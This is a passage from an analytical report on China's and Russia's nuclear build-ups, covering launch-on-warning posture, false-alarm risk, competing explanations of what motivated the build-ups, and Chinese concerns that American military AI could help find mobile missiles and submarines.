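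In an exercise in November 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch from the battalion's current position. Kristensen and colleagues think this suggests that the Rocket Force practices launching on warning. The Chinese account did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional. If they were conventional, the exercise is evidence that crews can act fast, but not of how fast a nuclear order could reach them.

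The largest gap is in deployed warheads. Kristensen and Korda count about 34 as of January 2026, up from 24 two years earlier. Even if all 34 were on ICBMs and China launched every one in time, about 24 would get past today's 44 American interceptors, on the assumptions used in earlier sections. That would be a terrible blow, but most of the missiles that the Pentagon thinks are already in the new silos would have no warheads.

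### Has China changed its posture?

American analysts agree that China is building the capability to launch on warning but differ on how far it has come. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2024 that China was bringing its newer silos into an early warning counterstrike posture. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Defense wrote more cautiously that China had "probably made progress" and would keep refining the capability for the rest of the decade. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that China had the sensors, alert forces and command system for a rudimentary version but did not appear to have adopted it.

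China's own description is closer to the older posture. On April 17, 2026, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the government's report to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the report, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, China describes its normal level of alert as "moderate". It says the Central Military Commission raises that level when the country faces a nuclear threat, and that China strikes back if it "suffers a nuclear attack". A "moderate" level of alert could still include a few units with warheads mounted or close by.

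Taylor Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Trøan, who study Chinese nuclear strategy, argue that the drills and new equipment do not prove a shift to launch on warning. According to Kristensen and colleagues' summary of the argument, China may want to disperse its forces in a crisis and be able to launch them quickly, without necessarily firing first or on warning. For decades, China has expected to arm its missiles in a crisis and launch them before an enemy could destroy them.

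This explanation fits the 2021 exercise well, because a truck-mounted battalion needs to fire and move quickly under any posture. It fits the silos less well, because they cannot disperse and China has now twice practiced firing several ICBMs in a row. China most likely wants to be able to launch its silo missiles on warning but does not keep them ready to do so in peacetime. It could combine the two postures by mounting the warheads only when a crisis begins.

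Outsiders might see such a change coming. China would have to keep many more warheads at the silo fields, and the units that now transport them would have less to do. Satellites could photograph new guard posts and storage sites, but they could not show whether a missile in a closed silo had a warhead on it.

### Is launch on warning compatible with no first use?

China has promised since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Defenders of launch on warning say it keeps this promise because an enemy that has launched nuclear missiles has already attacked, even if none has exploded yet. The 2013 textbook takes this position, and Cheng finds the same assumption in articles from the Rocket Force's engineering university, which treat an enemy first strike as the trigger for launching.

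Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at the foreign ministry, took the opposite view in 2019, saying that launch on warning would violate no first use and calling on all nuclear powers to abandon it. Fu spoke as a serving official, while the textbook presents military thinking that the government has not necessarily adopted. But China started work on its silo fields less than a year later, and the government may have changed its mind since he spoke.

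The textbook's argument works only if the warning is correct. If China launched on a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating. Keeping its promise not to use them first would then depend on the quality of China's sensors as well as its leaders' intentions, a problem that storing warheads separately from missiles did not create.

In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office restated the country's policy in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The paper promises no first use "at any time and under any circumstances" and bases defense policy as a whole on "striking only after being attacked". It also says China is improving its early warning, its rapid response and its ability to penetrate missile defenses. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*,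 takes this as a tacit admission that China is expanding its forces to strengthen a defensive strategy.

The white paper does not mention early warning counterstrike, and its wording would permit either posture. Someone who thinks an attack begins at launch can read "after being attacked" as allowing China to fire while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, though Fu could read the same words as forbidding it.

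### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Launch on warning gives China no clear way to respond to an attack with conventional weapons. Conventionally armed American cruise missiles could destroy radars, command posts and mobile launchers in eastern China. If China strictly kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, it would have to let its ability to retaliate shrink. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

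According to Cheng, a 2004 manual for China's missile forces lists conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, energy plants and major cities among the reasons for "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", while reaffirming China's policy of no first use. China could then threaten a nuclear response to such attacks without having decided to carry it out. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on China, thinks the passage may be a bluff meant to deter conventional attacks.

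Some Chinese analysts would go further and give up China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, partly because of American missile defenses and conventional weapons. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired general who supports the pledge, calls them a minority. Song Minghang, a Chinese graduate student, modeled a Chinese first strike on the United States and concluded that missile defenses would stop all but a few missiles, so China had little to gain from striking first. Song added that any country facing destruction would probably abandon such a pledge anyway.

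The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) blames the danger mainly on the American preference for striking deep into enemy territory early in a war. Such strikes might lead China to use its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. Because missiles such as the DF-26 can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, an American attack on conventional units could look like the start of a campaign against China's nuclear forces.

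Warning sensors would not remove this confusion. Cruise missiles and stealth bombers give off much less heat than an ICBM and can stay below a radar's horizon. A successful conventional strike on the warning radars would also make it harder for China to tell whether a nuclear attack was following. China could then wait and risk losing its silos, or fire with less evidence than its own textbook requires.

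### What faster launch would gain

Launch on warning benefits the silo missiles far more than any other part of China's force. The table compares the two postures, using the same assumptions about American warheads and interceptors as the earlier calculations. It counts only single-warhead missiles in the desert silos and assumes that every missile works, has its warhead mounted and carries no decoys.

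| Silos with missiles | Posture | Missiles launched | Arrivals, 44 interceptors | Arrivals, 400 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Absorb the attack | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 320 | Absorb the attack | 12 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | Launch on warning | 100 | 90 | 6 |
| 320 | Launch on warning | 320 | 310 | 226 |

Filling every silo would let about one more Chinese warhead reach the United States if China absorbed the attack before retaliating, and 220 more if it launched on warning against today's defense. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reaches a similar conclusion with its own model, in which no more than two or three Chinese ICBMs survive a first strike even if China fills its new silos with armed missiles. China probably would not spend so much on 320 silos unless it meant to launch from them on warning or wanted them mainly to use up American warheads.

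China's mobile missiles reduce its need to launch on warning. If a quarter of them survived an American first strike, China could still land about 40 warheads. Launch on warning is therefore insurance in case American forces can find most of the mobile launchers.

### Acting on a false alarm

The main danger of launch on warning is launching in response to a false alarm, and the Soviet Union came close to doing so on September 26, 1983. Shortly after midnight, its new warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman ICBM, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control center, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet radars never detected any warheads. Investigators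 concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and Soviet leaders might well have waited even if he had reported an attack. The danger would be greater in a country whose plans depended on firing within minutes. If a similar reflection caused a false alarm from a Chinese satellite, the command center would receive the alert after about four minutes, but radars could not show that no missiles were coming until roughly 16 minutes later. To avoid launching by mistake, Xi would have to hold fire for those 16 minutes despite the satellite alert.

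The United States guards against false alarms by requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Sunlight reflected off clouds can trigger a false alarm from a satellite but not from a radar. If the satellites and the radars each gave one ten-minute false alarm a year, and the causes were unrelated, the false alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years.

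China has both kinds of sensor and could adopt the same rule. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, doubt that it has done so. They find that Chinese researchers mostly look for technical ways to reduce false alarms and pay little attention to rules that would slow a launch. Many want to merge the data from all sensors into a single assessment, often using machine learning. Merging the data can be faster and more accurate, but officers may no longer be able to see whether the satellites and the radars each detected the attack.

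In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show a Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

Richter and Tom admit that they cannot be confident about China's actual rules, which are secret. Technical journals are a poor source for them because engineers write about sensors, not about what Xi must be told before he gives an order. Some Chinese officers take the risk of false alarms seriously. An expert writing in the military's newspaper in 2021 cited the 1980 and 1983 incidents to argue against automatic retaliation, and Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

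China's larger force could make its leaders calmer. When they had 20 missiles, they might have feared that even a small attack would disarm them. Now that they have hundreds of silos, they can ignore an alarm that shows five incoming missiles, as Petrov did, because five warheads could destroy at most five silos. It would be much harder to wait for an alarm to prove false if it showed hundreds of missiles.

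Mounting warheads only in a crisis would remove most of the peacetime risk, because few missiles would be ready to fire if an alarm sounded. But China would then be arming its missiles just when its leaders most expected an attack. Petrov had doubted his satellites' warning partly because an attack by five missiles made no sense. Xi might find a false alarm far more believable if American aircraft were already bombing Chinese radars in a war over Taiwan.

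## Whether American forces caused the build-ups

Putin says Russia built its new weapons because of American missile defenses. China has never officially explained its build-up, as the researcher David Logan points out in CSIS's *China’s Expanding Nuclear Capabilities*. Many analysts argue that American forces threatened each country's second strike and that each government built up its forces to restore it.

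Russia was insuring a second strike it already had, while China was probably building its first reliable one, so neither was literally restoring a capability it had lost. Even if an American attack had destroyed 95 percent of Russia's deployed missile warheads, the rest could have overwhelmed 44 interceptors. Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Risks and Realities of China’s Nuclear Forces* argues that China has probably never had a survivable enough deterrent against the United States, which is consistent with Wu's model. The causal question is whether the two countries would have built up their forces if American defenses had stayed small and American weapons had stayed less accurate.

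### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what we should expect to see if each motive were the main one.

| Motive | Timing | Weapons | Size | Internal debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a second strike | After American forces improve, or when planners expect them to | Weapons that survive an attack or get past defenses | Enough for retaliation, then a halt | Worry about survival and interception |
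| Prestige | When leaders want recognition | Novel weapons, or the same types the superpowers have | A few showpieces, or a superpower-sized force | Talk of status |
| Pressure from designers | When money becomes available | Designs that already exist | Whatever the budget allows | Lobbying by industry |
| Coercing neighbors | Before or during a regional confrontation | Regional and low-yield weapons, with ICBMs to keep the United States out | Enough to deter American intervention | Plans for nuclear threats in a local war |
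| Parity | Steady growth toward the American total | A similar mix to the American force | About 3,700 warheads | Comparisons with American numbers |

Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. A truck-mounted ICBM, for example, makes retaliation more certain, adds to a country's prestige, and might make an American president hesitate to defend Taiwan. The timing of a build-up and the internal debate about it are often better evidence of its cause than the weapons themselves.

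### Putin's two accounts

On December 13, 2001, Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin called this a mistake, but said that Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defenses and that the decision did not threaten its security. He proposed that each country cut its strategic arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. According to the Southeast Missourian, his spokesman Sergei Yastrzhembsky had already promised a calm reaction because Russia's nuclear missiles were sufficient. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed Putin's statement and agreed that Russia faced no threat.

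In March 2018, by contrast, Putin told parliament that "apart from protests and warnings", Russia had responded to American missile defense by working intensively on new weapons ever since the American withdrawal, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. "Nobody wanted to talk to us," he said. "Now listen to us." WHYY's *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can’t be intercepted* (2018) noted that he was standing for re-election on March 18.

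These statements conflict less than they seem to. In 2001 the United States had no interceptors defending its mainland, and by 2018 it had 44. Even then, Putin said that Russia's existing missiles could get through, and he was mostly warning about what the system could become.

Both statements also suited him politically, so neither is good evidence of what he privately believed. In 2001 he wanted a new agreement with Washington and could not stop the withdrawal, so sounding alarmed would only have shown weakness. In 2018 a foreign threat helped justify expensive weapons to voters. He also boasted that 15 years of Western attempts to restrain Russia had failed, according to TASS's *Putin points to failure of West’s arms race policy* (2018), which sounds more like a claim to status than concern about interceptors.

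### Soviet designs and Russian money

Several of the ideas behind Russia's new weapons are much older than the American defenses they are supposed to counter. Soviet designers began work on an intercontinental glider in the 1980s, and they had studied nuclear engines for bombers and cruise missiles decades earlier. In the early 1960s the physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed a giant nuclear torpedo for attacking harbors. The Sarmat missile replaces a Soviet one that was wearing out anyway.

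This history does not rule out American influence. The Soviet glider was a response to Reagan's plan for defenses in space. The age of the design also does not explain why a later government paid to finish it. Russia could afford to do so in the 2000s as its economy recovered, but the United States left the treaty at almost the same time. By Putin's own figures, in Truthdig's *Read and Watch Vladimir Putin’s Russia State of the Nation Address*, the share of Russians in poverty fell from 29 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in 2012. A richer Russia might have finished some of these weapons even if the treaty had survived.

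The most systematic attempt to separate the motives is a study that Hanna Notte and four colleagues published in the *Nonproliferation Review* in 2021. They traced the development of Avangard, Burevestnik, Poseidon, Kinzhal and Tsirkon, asking the same questions about each weapon and using Russian-language sources, declassified intelligence and satellite images. *Russia's novel strategic weapons* (Alvira 2022) summarizes their findings.

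They found a foreign threat behind all five weapons. For Avangard and Burevestnik, the threat was American missile defense. For Kinzhal and Tsirkon, it was the American lead in precision strike weapons, which Russia wanted to match. Poseidon may have begun as a way to discourage the United States from expanding its defenses, but Russia now presents it as a multipurpose weapon that can also attack ships and submarines.

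Domestic factors influenced which old designs Russia revived and how quickly they advanced. The government wanted the prestige of weapons no other country had. Industry expected side benefits from the research, and finishing abandoned Soviet projects may have been a way to recover money already spent. A weapon's progress seems to have depended on how well the design bureaus and other companies cooperated.

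The study's main weakness is that it covers only five weapons that Russia chose to pursue, and none that Russia dropped. Designers of the dropped projects may have pointed to the same American threat. If they did, the threat cannot explain why these five went ahead.

In *What New Russian Nuclear Weapons Mean*, Warren (2025) also concludes that Russia feared the combined effect of future American defenses and counterforce. He adds that the new weapons are not much more accurate than the old ones and would do little to help Russia destroy American nuclear forces. This is evidence against the view that Russia was seeking superiority. Sarmat, which he does not cover, could attack American silos, but so could the missile it replaces.

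American missile defense is the best explanation for Russia's interest in evading interceptors. Prestige and the interests of its arms industry help explain why Russia chose such exotic weapons and persisted after repeated failures. New START probably mattered too, because Russia could not deploy many more warheads without breaking the treaty but could change how they would reach their targets.

### Zhang's argument: a new adversary

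Zhang draws on Chinese-language sources that Western scholars have rarely used. He argues that China has always based the size of its nuclear force on the country its leaders saw as their main enemy.

In 1965, when China was at odds with both superpowers, it planned four missiles. The two with the shortest ranges were meant to hit Soviet targets and American bases in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines. The third was meant to hit Moscow and the American bomber base on Guam, and only the fourth, the DF-5, was meant to hit the continental United States. After the border clashes of 1969, China redirected the program against the Soviet Union and rushed one warhead into production before a test had proved the design. By the time China judged its force sufficient in the 1980s, it could hit Soviet cities but could hardly retaliate against the United States. This did not worry its leaders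 much, because the United States was then almost an ally.

Zhang writes that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011. China's existing nuclear force no longer gave its leaders the reliable ability to strike back that they required, and the military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of a new force. The leaders worried most about whether Chinese missiles could survive American counterforce and get past American defenses. Zhang expects the final size of the force to depend heavily on how far the United States develops both.

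Unlike a theory based only on American weapons, Zhang's account explains why China did so little in the years after 2002. But it also makes politics part of the cause, because in this account American missiles and interceptors became a reason to build hundreds of silos only once China's leaders thought they might have to face those weapons.

Before the surge began, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American capabilities might push China to expand its force, adopt launch on warning, or prepare for limited nuclear war. China has since expanded its force and seems to be preparing for launch on warning. A forecast is more impressive than an explanation after the fact, but one with three possible outcomes had a fair chance of being partly right.

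*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) puts more weight on conventional weapons. It draws on Chinese-language writings to show that Chinese strategists increasingly see American non-nuclear weapons as a threat to China's nuclear forces. The silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which fits this fear. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) likewise reports that Chinese authors now say precision weapons and missile defenses, among other things, can undermine a nuclear deterrent.

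Chinese strategists also increasingly fear that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. One reason is that the United States has developed lower-yield warheads. Another is that China's conventional forces have grown stronger, so the United States might be tempted to use nuclear weapons if it were losing. If so, China's nuclear insecurity is partly a result of its own growing conventional strength.

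### Zhao's case for politics

In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) accepts that American forces worried Chinese planners but doubts that those forces were the main cause of the build-up. He points out that China did not expand quickly after Reagan announced his missile defense program in 1983 or after the United States left the ABM Treaty. American forces then improved gradually and fairly openly, while China began three silo fields at almost the same time.

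Zhao also argues that silos are a poor answer to missile defense. Decoys, maneuvering warheads and unusual flight paths would be cheaper, and Russia chose that approach. This is a good argument against missile defense as the sole motive, but a weaker one against counterforce as a motive, because Zhao himself says that large numbers of silos may help prevent a disarming strike.

His next piece of evidence is that China's own nuclear experts were surprised by the build-up. Shortly before outsiders found the silos, senior experts, including military ones, were saying that the deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. But by 2018 some Chinese scholars had warned that the force had too little redundancy, and in 2019 specialists at the Rocket Force's engineering university called for faster silo construction. Many participants in this debate about survivability did not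 expect a build-up on this scale.

Finally, Zhao asks why Beijing did not blame Washington. If American weapons had been the main reason, saying so would have put pressure on the United States. Instead, Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion. But these denials are weak evidence about motive, because China has always been secretive about its nuclear forces and had good reason to hide silos that were not yet ready.

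Zhao himself attributes the build-up to Xi Jinping's desire to change how the United States treats China. In his view, Xi believes a larger arsenal would convince Washington that China's rise is irreversible and that the United States must accept coexistence. Zhao calls this role a "strategic counterbalance". He thinks both ambition and fear motivated Xi, who expected American hostility to grow as China caught up.

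Xi's early speeches support both this reading and Zhang's. In December 2012, 19 days after becoming leader, he told the missile force's generals that their force was a "pillar of our status as a great power". In the same speech, he told them to plan for military intervention by "a powerful enemy", according to an internal summary that The Japan Times (2024) describes. The summary does not show whether status or the military threat mattered more to him.

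In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) moves further from the idea of a single plan, saying that widening gaps in perception shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does.

### Parity and coercion

Several senior American officials, including a former head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, have said that China wants to match or surpass the United States. Kristensen and colleagues reply that China would fall far short even under the Pentagon's highest projection. One of the officials, Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, answered that this was not "purely a numbers game" and that the forces in the field and their readiness also mattered. But China is furthest from parity in readiness, since nearly all its warheads are in storage. Cheng judges that parity is probably not a Chinese goal, though the arsenal will keep growing if leaders think the strategic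 environment requires it.

The size of China's arsenal does not show whether American forces caused the build-up, because a purely defensive planner could want almost any number of warheads. Suppose China wants ten warheads to reach the United States after absorbing a first strike. Ten is Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold for defeating damage limitation. The table shows how many single-warhead missiles China would need, assuming that all are armed, all survivors work, there are no decoys, and the defense performs as in earlier sections.

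| Share that survives | 44 interceptors | 400 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 1,040 |
| 5% | 410 | 2,080 |

The most pessimistic Chinese planner would want more deployed warheads than the United States has, so a Chinese force of 1,000 or even 2,000 would not prove that China had given up its old strategy. The second-strike explanation is weaker as a result, because almost no build-up could refute it.

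The evidence on coercion as a motive is mixed. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis 2025) places the build-up in the context of an aggressive foreign policy that became especially evident under Xi. China's DF-26 missiles can reach its neighbors but not the American mainland. The Pentagon also thinks China is probably developing warheads with yields below ten kilotons. These would suit limited strikes in a regional war, but they could also help deter American limited strikes by allowing China to reply in kind.

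According to the Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, China's past coercion relied on threats to escalate with precision conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks, and there is no evidence that its leaders adopted nuclear first use for this purpose.

Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, tested six explanations for that development against China's forces, doctrine and policymaking. They found strong support for three: a secure second strike, great-power status, and a "nuclear shield" that would deter the United States from intervening or using nuclear weapons while China fought a conventional war, most likely over Taiwan. They found weak support for bureaucratic politics, and the least for battlefield nuclear weapons and a bid for superiority.

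China needs nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, whether it wants to deter an American attack or keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. The same silos and submarines can therefore serve both purposes. China might build them out of fear and later find that they make an attack on Taiwan less risky. Taiwan would then be in about as much danger as if China had built them for that purpose.

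### Why the surge came so late

American interceptors alone cannot explain China's build-up. The United States added 14 interceptors between 2013 and 2017, enough to engage only three or four more warheads, while China has added about 330 warheads since 2019.

Development time does not explain the delay after 2002 either. China has had solid-fuel ICBMs since 2006 and could have started digging silos for them years earlier than it did.

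If Zhang is right that China settled the scale of its force in 2015–16, several popular explanations rely on events that happened too late. Writing in Good Authority in 2021, Cunningham and Fravel pointed to the Pentagon's 2019 interest in space-based defenses, the Aegis test against an ICBM-class target, and the collapse in relations since 2020. The Aegis test took place eight months after China began digging the silos. Zhao stresses that Xi ordered the military to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence in March 2021, but that was a year after the digging began. These events may have led Xi to enlarge or speed up the program, but they cannot have started it, and neither can Golden Dome, which Trump announced in 2025.

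Other possible causes came early enough to have contributed to China's build-up. American counterforce had improved greatly by 2015, which explains why China wanted mobile missiles, early warning and more targets for the United States to have to hit. But the improvement was gradual, so it does not explain why the build-up was sudden. Projected American defenses help explain its size, since Chinese planners were choosing missiles that would serve for decades.

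Worsening relations with the United States best fit the timing of China's build-up. China was already worried about Obama's shift toward Asia when Xi took power in 2012, and Xi expected more hostility. Greater wealth made it possible to build three silo fields at once, but it gave China no particular reason to build them, and China had been growing richer for decades without doing so.

Most plausibly, distrust of the United States led China to begin its build-up when it did, while American counterforce and the prospect of larger defenses shaped what it built. A desire for status may explain why the build-up went further than many Chinese experts thought necessary. It probably would not have happened without American forces, but those forces had existed for years without causing one.

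If Zhang is right, limits on American defenses and counterforce could slow China's expansion considerably. Zhao's view implies that such limits would help less unless relations also improved, although he too warns Washington against adding to China's insecurity.

### The cases compared

Neither government has published most of its decisions, so the table counts years from the earliest known sign of a program, such as funding or construction. For Avangard, the count runs from the American withdrawal in 2002 to the first full regiment in 2021. Estimates of arrivals assume today's 44 interceptors and the conditions used in earlier sections.

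| Program | Response | Years to deployment | Status in late 2026 | Contribution to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Evade the defense | At least 11 so far | One missile possibly installed | Small after a first strike, large if launched on warning |
| Avangard | Evade the defense | About 19 | 12 deployed | At most 12 warheads, and very few after a first strike |
| Burevestnik | Evade the defense | About 25 so far | In testing | None yet |
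| Poseidon | Evade the defense, hide | At least 12 so far | In testing | None yet, later up to six warheads per surviving submarine |
| Russian uploading | Add warheads | Months for submarines | Not known to have begun | About 32 more arrivals per surviving submarine |
| Russian anti-satellite weapons | Attack the defense | Unknown | Laser deployed, nuclear weapon alleged | Unproven |
| Chinese silo fields | Add warheads, launch on warning | About 10 | Probably over 100 of 320 loaded | About one arrival after a first strike, up to 310 if launched on warning |
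| Chinese truck-mounted ICBMs | Hide | Unknown, first model in 2006 | 132 launchers | About 40 arrivals if a quarter survive |
| Chinese missile submarines | Hide | Unknown | Six in service | Up to 12 warheads per surviving submarine within range |
| Chinese early warning | Launch on warning | At least 17 so far | Radars and about five satellites | Little alone, but makes the silos far more useful |
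| Chinese orbital glider | Evade the defense | Unknown | Tested in 2021 | None yet |

Russia's four new weapons have taken the longest and so far add the least to its ability to retaliate. If Russia had urgently needed to restore that ability, it would have done better to spend the money on mobile missiles, submarines and early warning satellites. China's programs, especially its truck-mounted missiles, add much more, as one would expect of a country that lacked a reliable second strike.

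### What the closed archives hide

Satellite images can show outsiders when China built a silo, but not why Xi approved it. He might have approved the same 320 silos either because a military study showed that too few missiles would survive an American attack or because he believed a larger arsenal would earn China more respect.

The most useful Chinese records would be the options the military gave Xi in 2015 and 2016. They might show how many warheads planners thought had to reach the United States, how large an American defense they expected, and whether Xi chose more than they asked for. The most useful Russian records would show who first proposed Burevestnik and Poseidon. They would support Putin's account if the military requested the weapons based on forecasts of American defenses, but weaken it if a design bureau proposed them to get work.

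Logan and Saunders suggest that American intelligence analysts could repeat their tests with classified data. Even those tests might not separate the motives, because officials tailor their arguments to the leader they want to persuade, and a leader can act for several reasons at once.

Future American decisions may provide better evidence. If the United States abandoned Golden Dome and China then slowed its expansion, the case that American missile defense helped cause that expansion would be much stronger. If China kept building at the same pace even after its missiles could reliably survive a first strike and get through American defenses, prestige, coercion or parity would become more likely explanations.

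## Chinese and Russian reactions to military AI

Chinese strategists worried about American sensors and precision weapons long before AI could do much to improve either. Jamestown, a Washington research group, cites Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University, who argued in 2018 that long-range conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Many Chinese researchers now think AI will add to that danger. On November 23, 2026, the New York Times published Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researchers' main warning is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster.

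Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for its missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the think tank CNAS said the American lead in advanced chips adds to Beijing's worry. But Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the review documents fears and forecasts but does not show that AI can already find Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones. The review also includes no official statement from Beijing.

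According to Noude, the New York Times suggests that worry about AI could still make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

### What Chinese researchers propose

As early as 2018, a report from Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI could upset deterrence without finding every missile, because making retaliation less credible would be enough (Saalman, 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). Leaders on both sides would then feel more pressure to strike first. The researchers wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers already worried both China and Russia.

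They suggested stronger silos, attacks on the enemy's sensors, and deception, including using AI to fool the enemy's AI. They also saw a risk that countries in an arms race might deploy unsafe AI systems.

Some Chinese researchers see benefits too. The same Tsinghua report argued that when governments distrust each other, better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote that AI could reduce the chance of a mistaken launch by making early warning more dependable. Both arguments are reasonable, but a sensor network good enough to show that China is not preparing an attack would also show where many of its launchers are.

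Several of the more recent studies look at how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past defenses. Others urge caution. Two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false data.

### The 90-second claim

The most quoted passage in the New York Times review comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing. They wrote that AI and other technologies could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The researchers were writing about the American process, though the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan presented the figure as the time left for decisions in nuclear crises generally.

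Neither Stanciuc nor Noude reports any basis for the 90-second figure. There is some support for the broader claim that AI could save time. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials say AI could speed up decisions and the sending of orders, with people still involved. General Anthony Cotton, as head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but neither he nor the officials in the TWZ article mentioned 90 seconds.

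American use of AI in nuclear command and control was also at an early stage. In January 2025, Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) reported that this area had remained off-limits to the military's AI experiments. The defense analyst Paul Scharre asked what data could train an AI for nuclear war, since self-driving cars still crash on highways despite abundant data. Two months later, Cotton still described AI in the nuclear command system as an opportunity.

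A missile usually takes about 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, which limits how long a president has to decide on a response. Software could shorten the analysis and the briefing, but radar still couldn't detect the warheads until they rose above its horizon. A president planning a first strike has no such deadline and could take days, so speed would matter mainly against moving targets.

Suppose a satellite detects a missile truck that can drive at 40 km per hour, and an American submarine missile needs 15 minutes to reach the area. If the decision to fire takes 30 minutes, the truck could be anywhere within 30 km when the warhead arrives. If it takes 90 seconds, the truck could be anywhere within 11 km. If one warhead can destroy a truck within 3 km, covering the area would take about 100 warheads in the slower case and 13 in the faster one. Knowing the local roads would reduce both numbers.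 Deciding in 90 seconds would therefore help the attacker, but destroying each truck would still take many warheads unless American sensors could follow it and the weapon could change course in flight.

### Finding missiles on trucks

AI could help find launchers by combining sources that each miss something. Intercepted radio signals, for example, may reveal a unit that no camera or radar has detected. Software can check whether two sightings could be the same truck and suggest where to look next.

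A single source produces too many false alarms to be much use. Suppose China's 132 truck-mounted ICBM launchers are on the road among 100,000 other large trucks. A program that recognizes 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of ordinary trucks for launchers would flag 125 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary trucks. Checking the flagged vehicles against a second, independent source of equal accuracy would leave 119 launchers and ten ordinary trucks.

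Even that rather generous result would not disarm China. If the United States destroyed all 119, the remaining 13 launchers would carry about 18 warheads. Assuming 100 loaded silos as before, a few missiles in silos would also survive, and about 12 of the combined warheads would get past today's 44 interceptors. The two sources would also share some errors, because neither can detect a launcher in a tunnel and a good decoy might fool both.

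The United States has used this kind of system, called Maven, in a war. The software combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and radar data, according to The Space Review. In March 2026 a Pentagon official showed how an operator could turn a detection into a formal strike plan with three clicks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used Maven in striking more than 1,000 targets in Iran within the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day.

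These totals show that AI can help a military choose and attack targets very quickly, but not how many of the targets were mobile launchers or how many launchers the search missed. Nearly nine months later Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still striking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

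The success of a nuclear first strike depends on how many of the enemy's weapons survive, so 13,000 successful strikes would not be enough if a dozen nuclear missiles were left. China is also much harder to search than Iran because it is far larger, has tunnels for its launchers, and could shoot down many of the drones that supply part of Maven's data. Chinese planners have good reason to take Maven seriously, but its record in Iran is not evidence that the United States could find nearly all of China's launchers.

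AI matters most once the launchers have left their bases, so it would add less to a surprise attack.

### Finding submarines

A submarine search records huge amounts of sound, nearly all of it from waves, animals and other ships. AI could pick out faint patterns that a human listener would miss, compare recordings from distant microphones, and direct underwater drones toward a possible submarine.

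American experts also worry about this. Saalman cites a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could threaten American missile submarines. It suggested that the United States consider putting ICBMs on trucks as a supplement.

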